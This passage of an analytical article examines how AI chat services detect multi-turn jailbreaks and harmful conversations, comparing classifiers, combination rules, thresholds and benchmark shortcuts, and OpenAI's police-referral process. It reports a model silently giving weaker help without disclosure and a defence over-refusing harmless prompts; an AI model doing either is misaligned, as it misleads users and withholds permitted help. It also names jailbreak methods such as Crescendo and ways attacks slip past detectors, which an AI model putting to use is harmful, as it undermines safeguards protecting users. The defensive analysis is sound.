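| STREAM | 18% | 14% | 90% | 87.2% |

STREAM cut the average attack success rate from 83.3% to 40.7%, a drop of about 43 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 51.2% is the relative reduction. Almost all of the drop comes from Crescendo and ActorAttack. X-Teaming still succeeded nine times in ten, whereas THRD, which can refuse by itself, stopped nearly all of X-Teaming's attacks on two smaller models. The fine-tuning mattered, since the same DeepSeek model achieved very little without it.

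How much a warning helps depends on how the chat model responds to it. With STREAM, Crescendo succeeded in 18% of attempts against GPT-4.1, but in 48% against OpenAI's o4-mini and a small Llama-based model. Without a moderator, all three had been about equally vulnerable. Safety summaries may also depend on the chat model's response, which would explain why OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use them as well as training a model to write them.

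GPT-4.1's MMLU score fell by about four points, or 47 questions, with STREAM and by less than one point with the other moderators. Kuo and colleagues nevertheless describe STREAM's effect on the models' abilities as negligible. Since STREAM changes nothing unless it issues a warning, the most likely explanation for the drop is that it often warned GPT-4.1 about harmless exam questions. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so STREAM's false-positive rate is unknown.

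On the Llama-based model, accuracy in school mathematics rose from 80.7% to 83.3%. The team suggests that the moderator sometimes added helpful reasoning, which would mean it was attaching safety warnings to arithmetic problems. A difference of this size could also be due to chance.

### From a flag to the police

Safety summaries affect what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI uses a separate process, which it described in April 2026, to decide whether to ban a user or call the police. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, search for signs of harmful activity in what users write and how they behave. Trained reviewers then assess each flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, who may appeal.

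If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further using structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A parent who has linked their account to their teenager's may still get an alert if the system and human reviewers detect acute distress, but cannot read the chats. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that these alerts often came late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In early 2026, OpenAI also promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

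#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated systems flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. The company considered telling the police at the time but decided that the account did not meet its threshold (Associated Press, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, 2026).

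About a dozen employees had reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had already loosened its criteria in the months before the shooting, with help from mental health and law enforcement experts. It did so because someone may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised publicly for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI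 adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

The classifier worked in this case. It flagged the account about eight months before the attack, and people read the conversations. But the threshold for referring an account to the police was much higher than the threshold for banning it. Lowering the referral threshold will catch more dangerous people, but it will also send the police to more people who only wrote about violence. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge that tradeoff, because the company has not published how many owners of similar banned accounts never hurt anyone.

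The ban had little effect because the attacker had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. A classifier that analyses a whole conversation, or even a whole account, has none of the person's earlier history when they sign up again. OpenAI has promised to improve its detection of returning users and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

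#### More referrals and earlier intervention

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. If ChatGPT still had about 900 million weekly users, that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users, which suggests that referral remains rare. Like Roblox's count of its reports, the figure does not measure the recall or precision of the process. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months.

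The same announcement extended the use of recent chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will share less information that someone could misuse when those chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and Income Magazine reports that the company may temporarily suspend users who keep returning to the subject. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to users it believes to be under 18 even without warning signs.

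Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from helping someone plan an attack, but it also removes the chance to calm them down. Taylor's concern about cutting people off applies here too. The Standard also cites a 2025 New York University study, which found that heavier moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram. OpenAI says it is working on these interventions with experts in mental health and violence prevention, but it had published no results when it announced the plan.

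### The privacy objection

Taylor notes that people tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell another person. Some will stop talking if they learn that a model is taking notes on their worst moments and that a stranger may read the transcript. The people with the most to hide may also be the ones who most need help. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it cited the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

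A conversation-level classifier doesn't have to keep anything after the conversation ends. Connecting separate conversations is more intrusive because the operator must store either the chats or something derived from them. OpenAI may keep even temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). It has also paid contractors to read conversations (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*).

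OpenAI responds that the summaries are short, temporary and confined to serious risks, and that human reviewers get limited access through secure systems. A two-line summary exposes less than a complete transcript, but it also picks out the most sensitive thing a person said and removes the context. The retention period therefore matters a great deal, and OpenAI has not given one. Its announcement also doesn't cover what happens to a summary when the user deletes the original chat.

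Some of OpenAI's business customers have an agreement called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the replies, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's safeguards for these customers had evaluated each request separately. In August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI staff read them (Help Net Security, *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, 2026).

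The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems analyse it there and send OpenAI a signal that identifies only the type of suspected misuse. The customer can then investigate in its own records and choose what to share if it wants to appeal. Anthropic later offered its business customers a similar arrangement.

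The design addresses objections to people reading private content, but not to automated analysis of it. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because OpenAI may have to act on a signal without being able to check the conversation behind it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has given few details about how it will handle false positives.

The same protection would be difficult to extend to consumer chats, where most distress and threats of violence presumably appear. A company can investigate an alert about an employee, but a person using ChatGPT alone at home has nobody to do this. A reviewer has to read what the person wrote to judge whether a threat is imminent and credible. If OpenAI's staff could see only a signal marked "violence", they would have to either ignore it or send the police without knowing what the person had written.

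## How conversation flags and message scores are combined

A chat system that runs a per-message scorer alongside a conversation-level classifier produces two results at every turn, and its operator needs a rule for combining them into one decision. In the table, s_t and p_t are the message and conversation scores, τ and θ are their thresholds, and z_msg and z_conv are the corresponding logits.

| Rule | When the system acts | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds |
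|---|---|---|---|
| Either | s_t ≥ τ or p_t ≥ θ | Misses | False alarms from both classifiers |
| Both | s_t ≥ τ and p_t ≥ θ | False alarms | Misses from both classifiers |
| Cascade | s_t reaches a low threshold, then p_t ≥ θ | False alarms | Misses by the cheap first stage |
| Weighted sum | w z_conv + (1-w) z_msg ≥ k | Borderline errors of both kinds | Cases where one confident mistake outweighs a correct score |
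| Lowered threshold | s_t ≥ τ, or s_t ≥ τ_low while p_t ≥ θ | Misses in risky conversations | False alarms in conversations that wrongly look risky |
| Warning to the model | p_t ≥ θ adds a note, and the chat model chooses its reply | Needless refusals | Warnings that the model ignores or overreacts to |
| Human review | Either flag sends the case to a person | Wrongful penalties | Delays and reviewers' own mistakes |

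### Acting on either flag or on both

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its conversation-level classifier does as well as the detector that Hu and colleagues tested, with a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. An invented message scorer flags at least one message in 50% of the harmful conversations and in 0.5% of the harmless ones. If the two make their errors independently, the results are:

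| Rule | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 921 | 27,972 | 3.2% |
| Scorer alone | 500 | 4,995 | 9.1% |
| Either | 960 | 32,827 | 2.8% |
| Both | 460 | 140 | 77% |

Used alone, the classifier gives about 30 false alarms for every correct flag, despite its 95.9% precision in Hu's test, because only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

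Under the "either" rule, a harmful conversation goes unflagged only if both classifiers miss it. This happens to about 40 of the 1,000 harmful conversations (0.079 × 0.5 × 1,000), half as many as with the classifier alone. The rule catches about 40 more harmful conversations but adds 4,855 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 of the additional flags is correct.

The "both" rule eliminates 99.5% of the classifier's false alarms but also half of its correct flags. The conversations it misses are mostly those in which no single message looks bad, which are the ones a conversation-level classifier is meant to catch.

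#### When the errors overlap

The 77% depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A crime novelist, for example, may set off both the scorer, with one violent sentence, and the classifier, with a plot that builds towards a murder. The next table shows what happens if the classifier flags a larger share of the harmless conversations that the scorer flags, while the number of harmful conversations caught by both stays at 460.

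| Share of the scorer's false alarms that the classifier repeats | False alarms under "both" | Precision under "both" | False alarms under "either" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (independent errors) | 140 | 77% | 32,827 |
| 10% | 500 | 48% | 32,468 |
| 20% | 999 | 32% | 31,968 |
| 50% | 2,498 | 16% | 30,470 |
| 100% | 4,995 | 8% | 27,972 |

Overlap between the two sets of false alarms makes little difference to an "either" rule but can make a "both" rule ineffective. At 20% overlap, their correlation coefficient is only about 0.07, which an operator could easily dismiss.

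The classifier and the scorer can also miss the same conversations. If the scorer catches only conversations that the classifier also catches, the "either" rule catches 921, the same as the classifier alone, and the "both" rule catches 500. If the scorer instead catches all 79 that the classifier misses, the "either" rule catches all 1,000 and the "both" rule catches only 421.

The three Llama analyses in Hu's test are an example of overlapping errors. Requiring two positive analyses instead of one cut the false-positive rate only from 5.8% to 3.2%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.1%. The stricter rule also lost about a fifth of the true positives.

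Errors are especially likely to overlap when one model produces all three analyses, because the same misunderstanding can affect all of them. The errors of a scorer and a classifier with different designs should overlap less, as Anthropic found with its activation probe and separate classifier. The operator can measure the overlap by running both on the same harmless conversations.

### Cascades and weighted sums

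If the second stage of a cascade makes the final decision alone, the cascade flags exactly the conversations that both stages would flag. It is the "both" rule with less computation. The average cost is

cost = c_1 + e c_2

where c_1 and c_2 are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. If the message scorer costs 1 unit, the conversation-level classifier costs 100 and the scorer escalates 5% of traffic, the average is 6 units instead of 101.

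At its usual threshold, however, the invented scorer would escalate only 500 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, so it needs a much lower threshold as a first stage. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set the first-stage threshold in its cascade of two language models to flag the vast majority of examples in its internal red-teaming data.

Even a low threshold may miss an attack whose early messages are entirely ordinary. The same paper describes a different first stage at OpenAI, a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. This suits slow escalation better, because even an innocent opening question about viruses is about biology. Grooming has no comparable subject to check for. The Arizona researchers who studied Roblox suggested reserving conversation-level checks for users whom the text filter had repeatedly caught, but a careful groomer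 might never trigger the filter.

A weighted sum uses the size of each score as well as whether it crosses the threshold. Suppose each classifier flags at a logit of 2, and the operator flags when the average of the two logits reaches 1.5. Neither classifier flags a conversation with two logits of 1.6, but the averaging rule does. A conversation with logits of 2.5 and -3 is flagged under the "either" rule but not under the averaging rule, because its average is -0.25.

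There is a theoretical reason for adding logits. If each logit is a well-calibrated log-odds of harm, and the two scores are independent among harmful conversations and among harmless ones, the log-odds given both is

z = z_conv + z_msg - log(prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds of harm before either score is known. Averaging the two scores with equal weights ranks conversations in the same order as adding them, so only the threshold needs to change. But a conversation-level classifier also receives the newest message, so the sum may count one alarming sentence twice.

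Anthropic's 0.55/0.45 weighting combines two judgments of the same exchange, so it doesn't show how to weight a message score against a conversation score. An operator would need labelled conversations with both scores to find suitable weights.

### Lowering the message threshold in a risky conversation

A conversation flag can also make the system stricter about later messages without triggering any action by itself. For example, the message threshold might drop from 0.8 to 0.5 once the conversation score reaches 0.6.

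| User's turn | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation score | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Message threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Message score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Action | None | None | None | Flag |

At turn 5 the conversation looks risky, but the message is mild, so the user gets an ordinary answer. The message at turn 7 does not pass, although it would have in a new conversation.

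To apply this to the million conversations, suppose that lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the scorer's recall from 50% to 80% and its false-positive rate per conversation from 0.5% to 4%. With independent errors, and with conversation flags that come early enough to affect the messages that matter, the results are:

| Message threshold | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision |
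|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 everywhere | 500 | 4,995 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 800 | 39,960 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 in conversations that look risky, 0.8 elsewhere | 776 | 5,974 | 11.5% |

The combined rule gains nearly all the recall of the lower threshold with 979 extra false alarms instead of almost 35,000. It works because the classifier flags a small group of conversations that contains most of the harmful ones, even though its precision is low.

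This rule also works less well when both classifiers make errors on the same conversations. The conversations that wrongly look risky include those of nurses, novelists and security researchers, whose individual messages are also more likely to score high. If the lower threshold flagged 30% of the harmless conversations in the risky-looking group instead of 4%, false alarms would rise from 1,119 to 8,392, and precision within the group would fall from 40% to 8%.

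Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make the company's detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may temporarily apply them to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations.

### Matching the action to the precision

Whether a precision of 3.2% is acceptable depends on what the flag does. Let q be the precision, B the harm that an action prevents in a harmful conversation, and C the harm it does in a harmless one. The action is worthwhile on average if

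q B > (1-q) C

or, rearranged, if B/C exceeds (1-q)/q. In the example with independent errors, B must be about 34 times C under the "either" rule, 30 times for the classifier alone and 10 times for the scorer alone. Under the "both" rule, B need only be about a third of C.

Steering has a low C because an instruction to be careful may make answers to a harmless user only a little more guarded, and often the user won't notice. B may also be low, because it depends on the chat model following the instruction, and some models followed STREAM's warnings much less than others.

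Steering can damage users' trust if the operator hides it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the model silently gave weaker help with some requests about advanced AI development. The disclosure was in a 319-page safety document (Fortune, 2026), and researchers who found it were angry. Understanding AI describes complaints that nobody could trust a model that became less capable without notice. Anthropic soon announced that it would instead openly switch such users to Claude Opus 4.8.

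Slowing a user down is another mild response. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises businesses that build on Claude to "warn, throttle, or suspend" users who repeatedly break its rules. A limit of one message a minute would barely affect someone who reads each reply before answering, but it would seriously delay an automated attacker that needs hundreds of attempts. The limit would also give slower checks time to finish.

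Blocking has a higher C because the user gets no answer, although a less capable model can answer instead. On Claude Opus 5, users can choose whether to switch to another model automatically or pause to edit the message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A mistaken block may also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those from its biology classifier. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

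A high B can still justify blocking at low precision. Anthropic defends Fable 5's strict biology safeguards this way, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. The same reasoning wouldn't justify blocking many legitimate requests to prevent mild swearing.

#### Review and account bans

Human review protects users from automatic penalties, but reviewers need time and make mistakes. In the example, the classifier alone produces 28,893 flags, which would take about 1,445 hours to review at three minutes each. The "both" rule produces about 600 flags, or 30 hours of work, but more than half of the harmful conversations never reach a reviewer.

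Review doesn't fully make up for low precision, either. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95% of harmful conversations and 95% of harmless ones. Among the classifier's flags, they would confirm about 875 harmful conversations and wrongly confirm about 1,399 harmless ones, a precision of 38%. Among the flags under "both", they would confirm 437 harmful conversations and about seven harmless ones, a precision of 98%.

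Bans based on one reviewed flag could therefore be wrong more often than right. Bans also have a high C, since the user may lose access to work and old conversations. Anthropic says it investigates patterns of violations before deciding on account-level measures such as warnings or, in severe cases, termination. Several flags are better evidence than one, unless they all come from the same misunderstanding.

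An operator can respond to flags differently depending on the conversation score. It could add an instruction at 0.6, send the case to a reviewer at 0.8 and block at 0.95, after measuring the precision in each band. THRD's three responses (normal, cautious and refusal) work this way.

### A configuration in OpenAI's Guardrails

Guardrails is OpenAI's library of safety checks for developers who build applications on language models. A developer lists the checks in a configuration file, such as this one:

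```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "input": {
    "version": 1,
    "guardrails": [
      {
        "name": "Moderation",
        "config": {"categories": ["hate", "violence", "self-harm", "sexual"]}
      },
      {
        "name": "Jailbreak",
        "config": {
          "model": "gpt-4.1-mini",
          "confidence_threshold": 0.7,
          "max_turns": 10
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The moderation check returns a score for each category, such as 0.95 for hate and 0.12 for violence, and a flag if the text violates any category (OpenAI's *Moderation*). The jailbreak check gives a language model up to ten turns of the conversation. The model returns a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the check flags a jailbreak only if the confidence is high enough.

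OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that a flag from any check blocks the request by default, so the file above applies the "either" rule. This makes sense here because the checks detect different problems. "Tell me how to make a bomb" is harmful but contains no manipulation, and OpenAI says the jailbreak check should leave it to moderation. An instruction to ignore all previous rules may be a jailbreak attempt even if it contains nothing violent or hateful. A "both" rule would let these two messages through.

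The developer can turn off automatic blocking with the suppress_tripwire setting and write a different rule. For instance, the application could block a message if its violence score reached 0.8, or if the score reached 0.5 and the jailbreak check also flagged the conversation. The moderation check's configuration lets the developer choose categories but not thresholds, so the application would have to compare the returned scores with the thresholds itself. Adding the violence score to the jailbreak check's confidence score would be harder to justify, since a language model's stated confidence isn't necessarily a calibrated probability. OpenAI warns that smaller models give noisier confidence estimates and may need higher thresholds.

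OpenAI recommends starting the jailbreak threshold at 0.7. Raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 should reduce false positives on edgy but harmless prompts, and lowering it towards 0.6 should catch subtler attempts.

How well this works depends on the model. OpenAI tested the check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With GPT-4.1, it caught essentially every attack at a false-positive rate of 1% and took a median of 3.0 seconds. The default, GPT-4.1 mini, took 1.5 seconds but caught no attacks at that rate. Perhaps the smaller model gives many harmless conversations the same high confidence as the attacks, so no threshold could separate them.

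At 90% recall, GPT-4.1 mini had 96.8% precision on this evenly split sample. That implies a false-positive rate of about 3%, close to that of the Zscaler detector. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, precision would again be only about 3%. A developer might therefore reserve automatic blocking for the moderation check and give jailbreak flags a milder response.

#### How to test it, and what happens when a check fails

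For checks that use the conversation history, the library's test tool normally processes each conversation once, as a whole. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* also describes a turn-by-turn mode, which is better for choosing a threshold for live traffic.

The combination rule also determines how much a broken check matters. If a check fails to run, perhaps because of a misspelled model name, the system by default continues as if the check had found nothing (OpenAI's *Quickstart*). Under "either", the other check can still flag content, but under "both" the system would never flag anything. A stricter mode raises an error instead, which is closer to Parloa's practice of blocking a reply when its guard can't produce a verdict.

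### Flags that arrive late

The rules also differ in speed. Let t_conv and t_msg be the first turns at which each classifier flags. If a flag stays active for the rest of the conversation,

t_either = min(t_conv, t_msg)

t_both = max(t_conv, t_msg)

Suppose the classifier flags a conversation at turn 5 and the scorer flags it at turn 9. A rule that acts on either flag intervenes at turn 5. A rule that requires both flags intervenes at turn 9, after the replies at turns 6 and 8 have gone out. Recall measured on finished conversations doesn't capture this difference, because both rules eventually catch the conversation.

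A check can also finish too late within a single turn. The Guardrails library can run checks before the model call, in parallel with it, and on the model's output. By default, users see nothing until every check has finished, but the developer can instead stream the reply while the output checks run. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, harmful content may then appear briefly before a check stops it.

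For an agent that can take actions, hiding the final text may not be enough. A model that starts work while a check is still running could issue a refund or send an email before the flag arrives. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be costly or risky. This makes every user wait longer, including the many harmless ones.

Once the user has read a reply, a flag can prevent only later harm. If h_j is the harm that the reply at turn j would do without intervention, the most that an alarm after turn t can prevent is

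Σ_(j>t) h_j

A late flag may prevent almost no harm when a jailbreak needs only one set of instructions to succeed. In grooming or a worsening mental health crisis, most of the harm may still lie ahead. A late flag can lower the message threshold, start a human review or, as in THRD's reply check, raise the risk score for the next turn. Apologizing for the previous answer and giving the number of a crisis line could help a distressed user, but it won't take back instructions an attacker has already received.

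### When a flag should expire

How long message flags last affects even the simple "both" rule. Suppose the scorer flags a message at turn 3 and the classifier flags the conversation at turn 7. If message flags last for one turn, the flags never overlap and the system does nothing. If they last for ten turns, the system acts at turn 7.

The most lenient option is to store no flag and reassess the conversation at every turn. The Guardrails jailbreak check does this using the last ten turns, so its response to a suspicious request can end once that request is no longer among them.

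OpenAI's *Quickstart* advises developers to add a message to the history only after it has passed the checks, so that blocked text doesn't go to the model again on every later turn. However, if a user sent ten reworded versions of a forbidden request, the jailbreak check would receive a history without the earlier attempts each time, and so would have no evidence of the user's persistence. A developer could avoid this by keeping a separate log of blocked messages for the classifier.

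Keeping the request has the opposite drawback, because one mistaken flag can affect many later questions. After a safety classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the conversation stays with the less capable Opus model unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger the same safeguards while the original request remains in the conversation, and suggests editing it.

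After THRD refuses one message, it refuses every later one. Ma and colleagues reason that later messages are probably part of the same attack and that assessing them would give the attacker more chances to find wording that passes. This reasoning depends on the first refusal being correct, which at a precision of 3% it usually wouldn't be.

A compromise is to start the stricter treatment at one score and end it at a lower one. If the conversation scores are 0.58, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.63, a single threshold of 0.6 turns the treatment on, off and on again. With a start at 0.6 and an end at 0.4, the treatment starts at the second score and stays on until the conversation has clearly become safer. The operator could also require several low scores in a row, so that one harmless question doesn't end the treatment.

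#### Restrictions on a user

Flags that carry over to a user's later conversations need more caution, because false alarms accumulate. If a harmless user has 40 conversations a month, each with an independent 2.8% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag that month is 68%. The chance is 31% for at least two and 10% for at least three.

If a single flag triggered a month of stricter filters, most harmless users this active would soon be under them. Requiring three flags would greatly reduce that number, but it wouldn't help a nurse or novelist whose false alarms come in clusters.

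This user has only a 32% chance of getting through a month without a flag, so a rule that required a flag-free month before lifting a restriction would often prolong it needlessly. Anthropic's allowance for "few violations" avoids this problem but may let a patient attacker return to the normal threshold sooner.

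## What the test results can and cannot show

Operators choose thresholds and a combination rule using recall and false-positive rates measured on a test set. A classifier can score well on that set without learning any multi-turn pattern if something simpler, such as a stock phrase or text length, separates the harmful conversations from the harmless ones.

### Shortcuts in synthetic conversations

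*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with lightweight jailbreak classifiers that run on ordinary processors. Two of the lightweight classifiers rely mainly on how often words and short phrases occur in a prompt and how rare they are elsewhere. One, a support vector machine (SVM), adds up a learned weight for each word or phrase, while the other, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. Both judge each prompt separately, so they are per-message scorers.

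To test them on gradual escalation, the team used templates to generate 500 conversations of five user messages each. The first message is an academic question, the second narrows it, the third adds a fictional setting and the fourth is a request for more specific detail. The fifth is a harmful prompt copied word for word from the team's single-prompt test set.

| Classifier | Conversations flagged | Median message at first flag | Flagged only at the fifth message |
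|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 100% | 2 | 3.6% |
| SVM | 96.0% | 5 | 71.2% |

LightGBM's perfect result mostly reflects how easy the test is. It scores each message separately, yet it caught every conversation, usually by the second message, so nothing in the test requires reading several messages together. Majhi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed templates partly explain the result. The wording varies with the type of harm, but there are only five types, so a phrase that identifies one conversation as harmful probably identifies many others. The test set also contains no harmless conversations, so a program that flagged every message would match LightGBM's recall and usually flag conversations one message earlier.

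The SVM flagged 96% of the conversations, close to its 95.5% recall on the single-prompt test set, which supplied the fifth messages. Most of these detections repeated the single-prompt result, because the SVM flagged nothing until the openly harmful fifth message. (Such late detections make up 71.2% of conversations in the paper's table, but 96% in its discussion of the results.) An attacker who stopped after the fourth message would have escaped the SVM in about 75% of the conversations, including the 4% that it never flagged.

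Putting harmless requests, such as a novelist's questions, into the same templates would help show whether LightGBM had learned to recognise the attack or only the template. The test could also use attacks written by people. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes MHJ, a collection of 537 such multi-turn jailbreaks that use tactics such as hiding the intention or asking for an unusual output format. Even these need to be compared with harmless conversations by similar writers, or a classifier may learn to recognise the style of professional testers.

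#### Recognising the dataset

Shortcuts can stay hidden when the test data comes from the same collections as the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this with activation probes trained on 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets and repeatedly holds back a random part for testing, one probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held back a whole dataset at a time, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the chance that a random harmless prompt outscored a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

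Another classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Since many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, recognising the dataset was often enough to predict the label. Using the datasets' official test splits did not prevent this, with an AUROC of 0.997. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not eliminate the gap.

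Majhi and colleagues found a much larger drop in recall when they trained on four collections and tested on five others, from about 96% to 27% for the SVM and 26% for LightGBM. LightGBM's mistakes would be especially damaging in a cascade, which would not escalate the 72% of attacks that LightGBM confidently rated harmless.

Mamba-130M, a small neural network, had an F1 of 0.981 on a test in which 97% of the prompts were attacks. Flagging every prompt would have scored higher, at 0.985. The network wrongly flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

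These experiments used single prompts. The risk is probably at least as great for conversations, because they give a classifier more text from which to recognise their source.

### When length gives the answer away

Length is a particularly easy shortcut, because many attacks need several turns and many ordinary chats are short. Here is an invented test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless conversations:

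| Length | Attacks | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 10 | 60 |
| 4 turns | 20 | 30 |
| 8 turns | 70 | 10 |

A rule that ignores the text and flags every eight-turn conversation has 70% recall, a 10% false-positive rate and 87.5% precision. Using the number of turns as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.85. Among conversations of the same length, the AUROC drops to 0.5, no better than chance.

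Conversation length is a somewhat useful signal if attacks on a real service tend to be long. But a classifier that depends on length will flag the people who use the service most and miss an attacker who gets an answer quickly.

The model card for opus-research's *Opus Moderation 2*, a small moderation model that classifies single texts, reports a related problem. The model had caught 99% of the jailbreaks in a test that contained 200 jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. The developer then added 400 legitimate long prompts from the same forums as the real jailbreaks, and the model flagged 49.5% of them at a threshold of 0.5. It still flagged 42.8% at a threshold of 0.7.

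This is the developer's own finding, and it does not fully isolate the effect of length. The card gives no matching figure for short harmless prompts from those forums, so the model may also have been reacting to the way people write there. The model had no false positives on another set of harmless texts, which included refusals and educational remarks with alarming words. The developer had added hard negatives to the training data specifically for that problem. They evidently removed one shortcut but left another, which recall alone could not have revealed.

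### The same classifier with and without the history

Some of a conversation-level classifier's advantage may come simply from receiving more text. To measure this, a researcher could run the same classifier on the newest message alone and then on the whole conversation, changing nothing else.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did half of this experiment. They gave Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's moderation model, the full conversation and told it to consider where the user's requests were leading. The guard judged each reply from the chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, in that context. If it found a reply unsafe, the system replaced the reply with a refusal.

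The guard served as a baseline for the team's own defence, TRACE, a version of the chat model retrained to write a hidden assessment before every answer. The model first lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as a claim of authority or a task split into parts. It then argues for both a harmless and a harmful reading of the conversation, scores each reading's plausibility from 1 to 10, and rates the overall risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at a rating of 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

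The training data included 4,000 conversations from five automated attack methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Many of those 600 escalated towards the final question, which makes them good hard negatives. The tests used 120 harmful goals that the team had kept out of training, with the five attack methods from training and two new ones. The table gives the share of goals for which an attack succeeded.

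| Attack method | In TRACE's training data | No defence | Llama Guard with history | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Yes | 90.8% | 89.2% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Yes | 98.3% | 94.2% | 21.7% |
| ICON | Yes | 86.7% | 70.0% | 1.7% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 49.1% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | No | 80.8% | 25.8% | 20.0% |
| AMA | No | 48.3% | 36.5% | 19.2% |
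| Average | | 74.9% | 55.1% | 14.5% |

Llama Guard, when given the conversation history, lowered the average attack success rate by about 20 percentage points. The team did not test it without the history, so the result doesn't show how much the earlier turns contributed. The guard classified finished replies, and it may be able to flag a reply containing harmful instructions without any context.

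TRACE's lead over Llama Guard averages 52 points on the five attack methods it was trained on but only 12 on the two new ones, so much of its advantage may come from that training. STAIR, an earlier defence trained without any multi-turn jailbreaks, nearly matched TRACE on the new methods, allowing 24.2% and 20.0% of attacks to succeed. However, STAIR also refused many more requests. In one test, it fully answered only 44.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 93.0% for TRACE.

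#### A comparison that changes only the context

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, ran both halves of the experiment. Their detector, JDPI, converts text into an embedding and compares it with typical harmful and harmless examples, called prototypes. If d_h and d_b are the distances to the nearest harmful and harmless prototype, the score is

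p = exp(-d_h / T) / (exp(-d_h / T) + exp(-d_b / T))

where the constant T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference.

The test conversations came from a public dataset in which attackers disguise words with a cipher and spread their instructions over several messages. About half of the harmless conversations contain toxic or alarming words. The researchers gave JDPI either the user's newest message or all the user's messages so far, without changing JDPI or its threshold. A conversation counted as flagged if JDPI flagged it at any point.

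| Input | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Newest message | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% |

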